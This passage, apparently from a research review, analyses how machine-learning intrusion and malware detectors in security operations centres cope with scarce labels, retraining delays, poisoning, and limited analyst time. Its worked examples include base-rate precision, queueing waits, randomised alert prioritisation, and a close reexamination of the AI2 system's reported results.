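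They also tried setting doubtful apps aside for manual checking instead of retraining the detector. This quarantined more than 35,000 apps and raised the F1 on the rest to 0.61, which was still lower than retraining had achieved with about 2,000 labels. If analysts are going to examine uncertain cases anyway, the team should use their verdicts for training.

Nearly 300,000 new samples of Android malware appear each month, so a budget of 400 labels would cover about one in 750. *CITADEL* (2025) therefore tries to learn from unlabeled apps. It randomly alters their features during training so that the model depends less on any single feature.

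### How long does a new attack go undetected?

The number of labels is only part of the problem, because an attack can do its damage while the defender waits for them. Suppose a variant circulates for *L* days, labels arrive *d* days after it appears, and the team retrains its model every *r* days. A label waits an average of *r*/2 days for the next retraining, so the share of the variant's life without protection is about

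(d + r/2) / L.

With L = 10, d = 3 and r = 7, the model offers no protection for 6.5 of the ten days, or 65 per cent. This illustrative figure assumes that the old model misses the variant completely, that the new one catches it as soon as it has trained on the labels, and that the attacks are spread evenly over the ten days.

| Change | Unprotected share |
|---|---:|
| None | 65% |
| Labels after one day instead of three | 45% |
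| Retraining every day instead of every week | 35% |
| Both | 15% |

The retraining interval is usually the easiest part of the delay to shorten, because retraining mainly takes computing time, whereas faster labeling requires analysts to drop other work. AI2, the system built by Veeramachaneni and colleagues, retrains daily. Analysts can block exact copies of an attack before the detector is retrained by writing a rule as soon as the attack is confirmed.

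Attackers can also shorten *L*. If they replace the variant every five days and the team still retrains weekly, about five in seven variants will disappear before a new model is ready. With daily retraining, the unprotected share of a variant's lifetime is still 70 per cent on average, mostly because labels take three days to arrive.

Slow labels made Miller and colleagues' detector miss more malware in real data. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent and without reviewers, it caught 92 per cent of malware when correct labels were available at once, 84 per cent when they arrived after a week and 80 per cent after four weeks. With the labels actually available at the time, it caught 76 per cent. *ActDroid* (2024) also found that label delays made continuously updated detectors much less accurate. Choosing which apps to label made up for the loss and reduced the number of labels by up to 76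 per cent.

More frequent retraining also has limits. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, its benefit began to fade once the interval was down to around two weeks. One possible reason is that, under the formula, switching from weekly to daily retraining reduces the unprotected share only from 6.5 to 3.5 per cent for a variant that circulates for 100 days.

For intrusions, *d* can be far longer than three days. If the label arrives only at the end of an investigation, after 53 days on average at NCSA, retraining may help against the next intruder who uses the same method, but not if attackers abandon that method within weeks.

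### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Retraining also gives attackers a way to change the detector. Suppose an intruder controls an accountant's account, which normally downloads 100 megabytes a day. The detector flags any day above 1.5 times the previous month's average, and the company updates that average every month. A sudden download of 1,000 megabytes would raise an alarm. But if the intruder stays just below the limit each day, the limit rises to 225 megabytes in the second month, 338 in the third and about 1,140 in the sixth. The intruder can then download 1,000 megabytes a day without an alert, because each update included the intruder's earlier downloads in the average.

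Kuppa and Le-Khac describe the same danger in industrial plants. An attacker who controls some of a plant's sensors could change their readings so slowly that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector reacts. The system would then record the false readings as normal and train on them. The researchers cite a real case in which an intruder reached a water treatment plant's controls and tried to set dangerous values. That incident shows that intruders can gain the necessary access, but it is not evidence of slow poisoning of training data.

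An attacker can also corrupt the verdicts. If an analyst emails the accountant about a login and an intruder who controls the account replies "yes, that was me", the analyst may mark the user as safe, and the detector will learn that logins from Singapore are normal for this account. This is another reason to ask by phone, even though a call takes a few more minutes.

Retraining a detector on its own verdicts can degrade it. Chen and colleagues describe DroidEvolver, an Android detector that saved analyst time by using its own verdicts as new labels. Other researchers later found that its mistakes quickly entered the training data and made it worse. Miller and colleagues' system used its own verdicts more cautiously, adding a malicious label only when the score was very high. However, it labelled as benign every program that nobody had reviewed or detected, so malware could still enter the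 training data with the wrong label.

The safest defence is to have people check data before the model trains on it, but this takes analyst time, and the shortage of that time is why labels are scarce. A team that can do 80 reviews a day can label at most 40 samples if two people must agree on each label. It can save time by reserving the second check for benign verdicts on events that resemble known attacks. The reviewers in Miller and colleagues' test erred at random, whereas an attacker would choose which labels to corrupt, so the test doesn't show how much protection these selective checks would give.

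Other defences need less routine work. The company could add a second, fixed download limit, such as 300 megabytes, which would catch the intruder in the third month. Analysts would then have to check every employee whose work had really grown that much. Before deploying a new model, the team can also test it on a fixed set of confirmed attacks and reject it if it misses one that the old model caught. This takes almost no analyst time unless a test fails, but it protects only against attacks the team already knows about.

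Kuppa and Le-Khac's drift detector compares both single samples and groups of samples with the training data, because many small changes in the same direction may be visible only together. They report that it resisted poisoning on two datasets, but they did not test it in a working SOC.

A team can also hold new data for a few days before training, in case analysts discover that some of it came from an attack. In the timing example with daily retraining, a two-day hold would raise the unprotected share from 35 to 55 per cent.

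## How many alerts can analysts investigate, and what does that demand of a detector?

Analysts split their working hours between labelling samples and investigating alerts. Those hours run out quickly because attacks are so rare that even a detector with very few errors raises mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999) worked out how few errors a detector can make and still be useful in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

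### The base-rate calculation

If a share *p* of *N* events are attacks, a detector flags recall × *p* × *N* attacks and false positive rate × (1 − *p*) × *N* benign events. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the precision. *N* cancels out, which leaves

precision = recall × *p* / (recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

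Axelsson imagined a small computer site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of alerts would be real. If recall fell to 70 per cent, 58 per cent of alerts would still be real. But if the false positive rate rose to one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alerts in that case, and doubted that any detector could reach a rate of one in 100,000 and still catch most intrusions.

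The figures for the site were guesses, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks are rare, as they were at NCSA.

The same formula gives the workload of a larger SOC. Suppose its detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and examines a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. Each day it flags nine attacks and 1,000 benign events, so precision is 0.9 per cent. At ten minutes each, a day's 1,009 alerts take 168 hours to investigate.

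Six analysts with six usable hours each can investigate 216 alerts at ten minutes per alert. If nine of those alerts are attacks, the detector can raise at most 207 false alarms among 999,990 benign events. Its false positive rate has to fall from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Even then, analysts would investigate 24 alerts for every attack they found.

Ten minutes per alert may be an underestimate. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an automated investigation system, reports a user study in which analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At 20 minutes, the team could handle only 108 alerts, and the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent. Some alerts take much less time. Staff could dismiss most alerts from the Berkeley laboratory's phishing detector in two seconds.

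### What happens if the team raises the threshold?

A team can also cut its alerts by raising the score at which the detector flags an event. This takes no engineering work, but along with removing false alarms, it makes the detector miss attacks with lower scores. How many it misses depends on how much the scores of attacks and benign events overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, set so that the first row matches the detector above.

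| False positive rate | Recall | Alerts a day | Precision | Hours of work |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 0.02% | 80% | 216 | 3.7% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 107 | 6.9% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 54% | 15 | 35% | 3 |

If the team limits its alerts to the number it can investigate in a working day, it misses one more attack a day. If it wants a third of its alerts to be real, it has to miss almost half of all attacks.

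Assuming that scores follow bell curves favors the detector. When many harmless events score higher than attacks, as the accountant's new laptop did, raising the threshold removes the attacks before those false alarms.

Many attacks cause several events, and the team needs to notice only one event per attack. If an attack causes ten events and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The real chance is lower because events from the same attack tend to resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Some attacks also cause few events, as when an intruder logs in once and reads a few files.

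### Measuring recall within the budget

The number of alerts that analysts can investigate in a given period is the alert budget, *k*. A useful test of a detector asks what share of attacks it places within that budget:

recall at *k* = attacks among the *k* highest-ranked events / all attacks in the period.

Accuracy says almost nothing about this, since a detector that never raises an alert can still score almost 100 per cent.

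The area under the ROC curve is more informative but can still mislead. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. For the bell curves above, the area is 0.999 out of a possible 1, yet the detector's precision was 0.9 per cent at a recall of 90 per cent. The team can use only thresholds with a false positive rate below about 0.02 per cent, so almost all of the area comes from thresholds that would produce more alerts than the team could investigate.

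A detector with a larger area under the ROC curve can be the worse choice. Suppose detector A ranks eight of ten attacks above every benign event and the other two in the middle. Its area is 0.90, and with a budget of 216 alerts its recall is 80 per cent. Detector B ranks all ten attacks just below the 10,000 highest-scoring benign events. Its area is 0.99, but with the same budget its recall is zero, because all 216 alerts would be benign events.

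The area is still a reasonable measure for comparing methods across many organisations. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure because SOCs differ in size and alert volume, so a result for one budget may not apply elsewhere. But a SOC choosing a product knows its own budget and can ask for recall at that budget. Ndichu and colleagues recommend setting *k* to the daily caseload and comparing any new ranking with a simple ranking by severity. The AI2 paper also reports results at several daily budgets.

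### Staffing and queues

Most SOCs have few analysts to spare. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), whose sponsors included the software company Elastic, found that the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is two to ten people, and that 79 per cent of the SOCs surveyed operate around the clock. Having six analysts on duty every day takes more than eight people working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. In a team of ten, that would leave hardly anyone to write rules, hunt for intruders or respond to incidents.

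SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need almost 94 analysts working without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every alert needs a separate investigation. The paper also says that nearly half of alerts are never investigated. TandemTrace, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, sponsored the paper and benefits if the shortage looks impossible to fix without automation.

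A team also needs more capacity than its average workload requires, because alerts do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order. If an investigation takes *s* minutes on average, with random variation, and the analyst is busy a share *u* of the time, the average wait before an investigation begins is

wait = *s* × *u* / (1 − *u*).

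| Share of time busy | Average wait, with ten-minute investigations |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

The SANS paper cites an estimate from CrowdStrike that attackers take an average of 48 minutes to move beyond the first machine they compromise. In this model, an analyst who is busy 90 per cent of the time would usually start investigating too late. Several analysts who share a queue can work closer to full capacity without long waits, but a night shift may have only one.

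*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden rises in alert volume rather than from the usual rate. If the team that can handle 216 alerts a day normally receives 200 but one day receives 1,000, it ends that day with a backlog of 784. With spare capacity for only 16 alerts a day, it needs seven weeks to catch up. If it normally received 150 alerts, it would catch up in 12 days. A team that sets its detector's threshold so that normal alert volume fills every analyst's day has no spare capacity to clear a backlog.

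### How people perform under load

The calculations so far are based on an analyst who spends ten minutes on every alert and always reaches the right verdict. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, while four did not.

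The "99%" in the title comes from one interviewee, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that analysts must check them anyway. Estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were. The interviews also suggested that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. For example, one SOC's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule for database attacks because "drop table" is also a command to delete data. The SOC could not turn the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

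This may help explain a disagreement in the research. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. When a tool correctly reports an old version of Java that the company has decided to keep, the alert still takes up an analyst's time, but staff may accept that the tool is doing its job.

Analysts' incentives can add to the workload. Some interviewees who worked for outside firms said that analysts forwarded almost anything suspicious because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Alahmadi and colleagues also note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick verdicts. The researchers spoke to a small group, mostly in Britain and in the security industry, whom they reached through senior managers, so these accounts show how the pressures arise but not how common they are.

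*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured performance directly by asking 52 volunteers, many of them students, to judge impossible-travel alerts like the accountant's. In one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were false, compared with 43 of 50 (86 per cent) in the other.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
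| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All alerts judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

Most of the fall in precision is the base-rate effect again. A person who escalated 78 per cent of real attacks and 20 per cent of false alarms in both groups would have a precision of 80 per cent in the first and 39 per cent in the second, despite performing equally well in each. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms harm performance, since participants in the second group took about 40 per cent longer over the same number of alerts.

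The groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they caught. However, each person in the second group saw only seven real attacks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also finished within an hour, too soon to show the effect of a long shift or months of false alarms. An earlier phishing email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found that people detected fewer attacks when 99 per cent of the messages were harmless, which is closer to the share in a real SOC.

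Analysts may also save time by skipping evidence. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations at a commercial SOC (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, 2025). The alerts included 22 from ten attacks that the researchers had replayed. The analysts often relied on assumptions about an alert without checking all the relevant evidence, and they switched back and forth between screens.

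The researchers then built a tool that gathers the evidence in one place and tested it on four other analysts. Those who used it collected all the relevant information about real attacks in significantly fewer steps. This second test covered only 36 investigations, and the analysts in the first test were interns with about three months' experience. Still, the results suggest that a SOC can gain capacity by shortening investigations as well as by reducing the number of alerts.

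An investigation can also fail after a correct alert reaches the right people. In 2013, a new detection tool at the American retailer Target flagged the malware that intruders were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to the company's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The alert would have counted as a success in a test of detection alone.

Staffing was the challenge that practitioners named most often in the 2026 SANS survey, though only 14 per cent chose it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Fifty-nine per cent of security leaders said that management pays close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, but only 32 per cent of practitioners agreed (SANS Institute, 2026). For ten years in a row, the most common measure of a SOC's performance has been the number of incidents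 handled, which a SOC can raise without catching more attacks.

### Better rules and fewer separate cases

A false alarm takes no analyst time if it never reaches the queue. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 million network alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days. The SOC reported 42 incidents in that period, about one for every 700,000 alerts. A minority of the rules caused most of the alerts, and the vast majority of rules never fired.

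The researchers inspected 54 noisy rules, interviewed two experienced rule designers and then measured which design choices added most to the workload. Three stood out:

- The rule looks for an indirect sign of an attack instead of the attack itself.
- It has no limit on repeated alerts, so one scan can raise thousands.
- It does not check whether the attack succeeded, for example by looking at the server's reply.

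Limiting repeated alerts has little downside, since analysts still receive the first one. Other improvements involve a trade-off. Rules that match a general feature of malicious behaviour should catch more variants of an attack than narrow rules, including later ones, but they also caused significantly more work.

Grouping alerts reduces the work without removing any of them. If the 1,000 false alarms in the example came from 50 misconfigured machines, an analyst could examine 50 cases instead. But an analyst who closes a group after checking only a few of its alerts can miss a real attack among the rest, as the DeepCASE example showed.

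Related alerts can also help a team decide what to examine first. In risk-based alerting, a method popular among users of the Splunk security platform, software adds up the warning signs for each machine or user. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but together they suggest an infection. Users have reported large benefits, including an 80 per cent cut in alerts, but nobody had tested the method systematically before Uetz and colleagues did.

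They turned it into a ranking and tested five assumptions about what distinguishes real attacks. The best was variety, the assumption that real attacks trigger several different rules for the same machine or address within an hour. Rarity, the assumption that unusual alerts are more dangerous, did no better than chance on average.

Across eight datasets, a weighted combination of all five had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity. The researchers set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven. In one dataset, 44 of the 9,186 alerts were real. The combined ranking placed 43 of them in the top tenth, while ranking by severity placed 28.6 there on average.

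That is a large improvement for a method that needs little computation, but the top tenth still contains more than 900 alerts, which would take about 150 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. In another dataset, the combination put 50 of the 51 real alerts in the top tenth, compared with 7.7 for severity. All 51 came from one simulated campaign, so an analyst following the severity ranking would probably have discovered it too, though with less evidence of what the intruder had done. The attack in the only dataset from a working company was also simulated.

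The combination is also harder to use in real time, because it scored each alert using alerts from both before and after it. With only earlier alerts, the average area fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A live SOC would have to wait for later alerts, perhaps half an hour for the variety score, or accept a worse ranking at first and update it as more alerts arrive.

### Ranking by expected loss

The most probable attack is not always the best one to investigate. A team with limited time can rank alerts by the loss it expects to prevent per minute of work:

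priority = probability of an attack × loss prevented / minutes needed.

Suppose one alert has a 30 per cent chance of being a $10,000 theft and takes ten minutes to check. Its priority, measured as expected loss per minute of checking, is $300. Another alert has a 2 per cent chance of being an attack, but could prevent a loss of $1 million and takes 20 minutes to check. Its priority is $1,000 a minute, so it should come first.

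The ranking depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If the true probability of the second alert is 0.2 per cent, its priority is $100 a minute and the order reverses. Many detectors produce scores that rank events sensibly but are not accurate probabilities, so a team has to check the scores against past verdicts before multiplying them by estimated losses, which are usually rougher still.

### When attackers know the ranking

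Attackers can also exploit a fixed ranking. If a team always investigates server alerts first and never reaches laptop alerts, an intruder can safely attack laptops. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) argues that attackers can often infer such priorities, for instance by obtaining the same software.

Suppose a SOC receives 100 server alerts and 100 laptop alerts a day and can investigate 100 in total. An undetected attack costs $300,000 on a server and $100,000 on a laptop. Each attack raises one alert, and the attacker knows the SOC's policy for choosing alerts but not which ones it will pick that day.

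| Policy | Expected loss from a server attack | Expected loss from a laptop attack | Loss after the attacker chooses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investigate all server alerts | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Investigate half of each at random | $150,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Investigate 75 server and 25 laptop alerts at random | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The best policy makes both attacks equally attractive to the attacker. If *q* is the share of server alerts that the team investigates, this happens when 300,000 × (1 − *q*) = 100,000 × *q*, so *q* = 0.75. With the same staff, this policy reduces the expected loss by a quarter compared with the fixed ranking. The probabilities have to reflect the possible losses, because an even split does worse than the fixed ranking.

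Random selection can also deter an attack. If either attack costs $80,000, the attacker would profit against the fixed ranking but lose money against the 75–25 policy. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies random selection to audits of database access and accounts for deterrence by letting would-be attackers choose not to attack.

The random policy loses more than the fixed ranking when attackers don't respond to it. If half of them attack servers and half attack laptops whatever the team does, the fixed ranking loses $50,000 per attack on average and the random policy still loses $75,000. Randomisation is therefore most useful against insiders and patient intruders who can learn how the team works, and less useful against criminals who send the same attack to thousands of companies.

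Real SOCs have more than two kinds of alert, and one attack may raise several. Laszka and colleagues model a defender who chooses a probability for each order in which to investigate the alert types, knowing that the attacker will pick the best response. Ten alert types have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and they proved that finding the best probabilities is computationally hard. Their method starts with a few orders and adds others only if they improve the result.

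*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extends the game over time, so that both sides can react to the alerts still waiting. Neural networks learn a good response for each side in turn, and the method combines these responses into a randomized policy. In tests with Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection system, on attacks from CICIDS2017, the learned policy cut losses by about half compared with dividing the budget evenly among alert types. The even division did much better than Suricata's built-in priorities.

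The built-in priorities did so badly because benign traffic raised, on average, about 48,100 alerts of the highest priority every half-hour, while the main test allowed only 1,000 investigations. The defender would never have reached a lower-priority alert. Four of the seven attacks, including password guessing and port scanning, raised only lower-priority alerts, so an attacker could use them without risk of detection.

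The policy's losses were only about 5 per cent higher when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources. But at ten minutes each, 1,000 investigations every half-hour would require more than 300 analysts. The researchers also multiplied the benign alerts from ten computers by 100 to imitate a larger network. The experiment is better evidence for how the policies compare than for how much a real SOC would save.

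A SOC can use part of the idea without solving a game. It can always investigate alert types that benign activity almost never triggers, as Tong and colleagues do, rank most of the rest, and reserve some investigations for a random sample of low-ranked alerts. Suppose the team with 1,009 alerts a day investigates the top 200 and 16 of the remaining 809 at random. Each low-ranked alert has a 2 per cent chance of being investigated, but if an intruder raises 50 of them over several weeks, there is about a 63 per cent chance that an analyst will examine at least one. The random sample also gives the team labels for events that its detector rates as harmless.

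### Flooding the queue

Attackers can also use up analysts' time. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who sets off many alerts with fake attacks, or feints, to hide a real one. A team that checks 216 of 1,009 alerts at random has a 21 per cent chance of examining any particular alert. If 2,000 feints each added one alert, the chance would fall to 7 per cent. Ranking alerts helps only if the feints look less serious than the real attack, and an attacker can choose feints that trigger high-severity rules.

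Grouping alerts is a better defence when the decoy attacks share a source, because 2,000 alerts from one address can become a single case. If the attacker uses many addresses, the team can still reserve part of its capacity for each type of alert, so that a flood of scans cannot displace every suspicious login. A flood is also a sign to the SOC that somebody is attacking.

The 2021 study proposes software that periodically highlights selected alerts and keeps the others from interrupting the operator. In its model, ignoring some alerts produced the lowest risk, because an operator who switches to every new alarm finishes few investigations. *RADAMS* (2021) develops the approach for industrial control systems and includes the operator's expertise, stress and efficiency. Its assumptions about stress come from general psychological research. A SOC would therefore need to find out how often its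 own analysts are interrupted, and what they miss as a result, before choosing which alerts to hold back.

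## Can one system meet all three limits at once?

AI2, which Veeramachaneni and colleagues described in 2016, is the clearest published test of whether one system can cope with scarce labels, changing attacks and limited analyst time. It starts with no labels, shows analysts a fixed number of cases a day and retrains on their verdicts. The results are ten years old, but Google described a system with a similar feedback loop in 2025.

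### The daily loop

The researchers tested AI2 on 3.6 billion log lines from an online platform with hundreds of thousands of daily users. AI2 ranks users rather than single events. Its 24 numbers for each user cover the day up to the user's last action and include the money spent, the shortest time from login to checkout and the number of places the user connected from. Each day, the system goes through five steps:

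1. Three outlier detection methods score every user.
2. The software converts the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1 and averages them.
3. It selects *k* users for the analysts. Half have the highest average outlier scores, and half have the highest scores from a supervised model.
4. The analysts label each of these users as normal or as a particular type of attack.
5. The software adds the new labels to the old ones and trains a new supervised model, a random forest, for the next day. It also refits the outlier methods.

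One outlier method measures the reconstruction error from principal component analysis. Another uses a neural network to compress and rebuild the 24 numbers through layers of 12, 6 and 12 units. The last estimates how common each user's combination of numbers is.

Averaging the raw scores would make no sense. The estimates of how common a combination is run from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻², and a low value is suspicious, whereas for reconstruction error a high value is suspicious. AI2 therefore takes the negative logarithm of these estimates, so that unusual users score high on every method. It then fits a flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to each method's scores and replaces a user's score *s* with

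F(*s*) = P(S ≤ *s*),

the share of users expected to score *s* or lower. A user with values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 averages 0.86 and ranks below one with 0.90 on all three. The system thus favours users whom every method finds unusual.

Veeramachaneni and colleagues call these values outlier probabilities, but they are not probabilities of an attack. If the curve fits well, about 1 per cent of users will score above 0.99 on each method every day, even if no one is attacking.

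The supervised model is meant to correct the outlier methods' false alarms and missed attacks. *Artificial Intelligence for Infosec*, a set of slides by AI2's lead author (Veeramachaneni, 2020), gives an example of each. Three machines looked infected with malware because they contacted the same three outside addresses at regular intervals, but somebody had set them to synchronise their clocks with those addresses. Another machine opened thousands of tiny connections to random addresses, which was malicious but received a low outlier score. After an analyst had labelled ten such events, the supervised model found 27 more in old data, all with low outlier scores.

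### Twelve weeks of results

The data contained 318 known attacks that the researchers could link to individual users. With a budget of 100 cases a day and no starting labels, AI2 found 143 of them in 12 weeks, while outlier detection alone found 42. When AI2 started with 28 days of labels, it found 211. The remaining counts in this table follow from the weekly detection rates that the paper gives for other budgets.

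| Cases a day | Outlier detection, 12 weeks | AI2, 12 weeks | AI2, week 12 only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 29 (9%) | 71 (22%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| 100 | 42 (13%) | 143 (45%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| 200 | 71 (22%) | 190 (60%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| 1,000 | 227 (71%) | 273 (86%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |

With 200 cases a day, AI2's recall rose from 13.3 per cent in the first week, when it did no better than outlier detection, to 86.8 per cent in the last. The rise was uneven, with recall at 22 per cent in week 3, 81 per cent in week 8 and 69 per cent in week 11. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last week is roughly 72 to 96 per cent, and it should be wider if the same criminals carried out several of the attacks.

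Starting labels helped most early on. By the last week, the area under the ROC curve was 0.940 without them and 0.946 with them. But the paper's text still gives different recalls, 50 and 60 per cent, for that week at 100 cases a day. Its table contradicts this, giving 63 per cent without starting labels, and only the table's figure fits the total of 143.

### Checking the headline figures

Veeramachaneni's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, titled its announcement *System predicts 85 percent of cyber-attacks using input from human experts*. The 85 per cent figure was the best result, from the last week with a budget of 200 cases a day. Over all 12 weeks, recall at that budget was 60 per cent.

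Comparisons with outlier detection also depend on the period. The paper reports a more than tenfold improvement in week 12, when outlier detection found three of 38 attacks. Over the whole period, at the same budget, AI2 found 2.7 times as many attacks as outlier detection. The paper also reports an average improvement of 3.41 times at 100 cases a day, which is close to the ratio of 143 to 42.

The claim of five times fewer false positives comes from comparing AI2 at 200 cases a day with outlier detection at 1,000. Analysts who check a fifth as many cases will see about a fifth as many false alarms. At the same budget of 200 cases a day, assuming one case per attack, AI2 would have raised 1,367 false alarms in the last week and outlier detection 1,397. The comparison is still a useful measure of work saved, because AI2 caught more attacks with 200 cases a day than outlier detection did with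 1,000.

Even 200 cases a day would fill most of a working day for the six-analyst team in the earlier example. In the final week, analysts would have checked about 42 cases for every attack found. MIT CSAIL said that after a few days an analyst might be looking at only 30 or 40 events a day. The smallest budget in the paper was 50 cases a day, and at that level AI2 found none of the 24 attacks in week 6.

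Recall here is the share of *reported* attacks that the system detected, so it leaves out any that went unnoticed. The paper calls the 12 weeks a deployment in some passages and a simulation in others. Since the researchers ran several versions of the system over the same weeks, the verdicts probably came from recorded attack reports rather than from analysts working live. If so, the test leaves out analysts' mistakes and delays.

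PatternEx, a start-up, sold the system. According to the MIT News article *A human-machine collaboration to defend against cyberattacks*, three of the paper's six authors co-founded the company and a fourth worked there. Their commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but nobody outside the company has published a repeat of the test.

The attacks were also limited to frauds against a consumer website, such as the account takeovers described earlier, purchases with stolen credit cards and abuse of promotional codes. Such fraud is frequent, which matters because the loop needs a steady supply of attacks to learn from. At 200 cases a day, AI2 found 46 attacks in its first six weeks, before recall passed 50 per cent. NCSA would have needed more than 15 years to collect as many at its rate of successful attacks.

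### How many users did AI2 rank?

AI2's false positive rate in the last week raises a larger problem. With 200 cases a day, of which about five were attacks, it was 4.4 per cent. The number of benign users must then have been about

195 / 0.044 ≈ 4,400 a day.

The other budgets imply the same number for that week, and the implied numbers for the other weeks range from about 2,500 to 4,400. Yet the platform had hundreds of thousands of active users a day. The data contained 70.2 million "entities", or about 836,000 a day, according to Veeramachaneni's slides, though these may include IP addresses and sessions as well as users.

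A chart in the paper also suggests that the number of active users was small. Reported attackers make up roughly 0.04 to 0.16 per cent of each week's active users. With an average of 26.5 known attacks a week, that would mean 17,000 to 66,000 weekly active users, far fewer than hundreds of thousands a day.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have tested a sample of users, first removed those who could not have been attackers, or calculated the false positive rate in some other way.

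If AI2 ranked about 4,400 users, a budget of 200 covered 4.5 per cent of them. Picking users at random would then have found an average of 1.7 of the 38 attacks in the last week, and outlier detection found three. Much of the tenfold improvement therefore came from comparing AI2 with a method that did little better than chance that week.

The experiment is good evidence that analysts' labels can greatly improve a ranking of a few thousand users, but it does not show that 200 cases a day would be enough to find most attacks among hundreds of thousands. On the whole platform, with 300,000 users, a false positive rate of 4.4 per cent would produce about 13,200 false alarms a day. Staying within 200 cases would require a rate below 0.07 per cent, and the paper doesn't report recall at a rate that low.

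### From one loop to shared models

*Shooting the moving target* (Arun and Arnaldo, 2019) describes later work by the AI2 researchers at PatternEx, whose platform had 70 models and more than 1,000 successful model deployments at over 30 sites. The company kept 27 central datasets, each with examples of one kind of attack and of benign activity. Its researchers and customers added examples to these datasets, and the platform updated each model weekly.

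In AI2's original loop, each site's models were trained on feedback from its own analysts. By 2020, according to MIT News, PatternEx instead supplied 170 ready-made models for 40 types of attack and used feedback from each customer to update the models for all of them. A new customer could therefore start with models trained on attacks seen elsewhere. This helps with scarce labels, though analysts' verdicts don't always carry over from one company to another.

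None of these reports gives recall or precision at the customers' sites. MIT News says the product found ten times more threats than ordinary anomaly detection with the same number of alerts, and still found more when the other system was allowed five times as many alerts. This matches the comparison for week 12 in the 2016 paper, so it is probably the same result. The network security company Corelight (2021) announced that staff from PatternEx, which it had acquired, were joining its new research group.

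In *The Holy Grail of 'Systems for Machine Learning'* (2019), two of the same authors, Arnaldo and Veeramachaneni, explained why such systems were still uncommon. They wrote that organisations rarely adopt the methods researchers propose because it is hard to obtain labels, deploy models and fit the models' findings into analysts' existing work. They recommended building and maintaining models within security operations instead of developing them offline on a representative dataset.

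### Attacks that never get a label

Analysts in a loop like AI2's label only the cases the system shows them. If an attack looks ordinary and resembles no labelled attack, neither half of the selection will include it. It gets no label, so the next model also ranks it low. This is a form of selection bias. The team may see precision rise from month to month while the same attacks keep getting through.

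Half of AI2's budget goes to outliers, so it can find new kinds of attack, but only if they look unusual. The machine with thousands of tiny connections had a low outlier score, so somebody probably had to find the first examples of that attack another way before the supervised model could learn from them.

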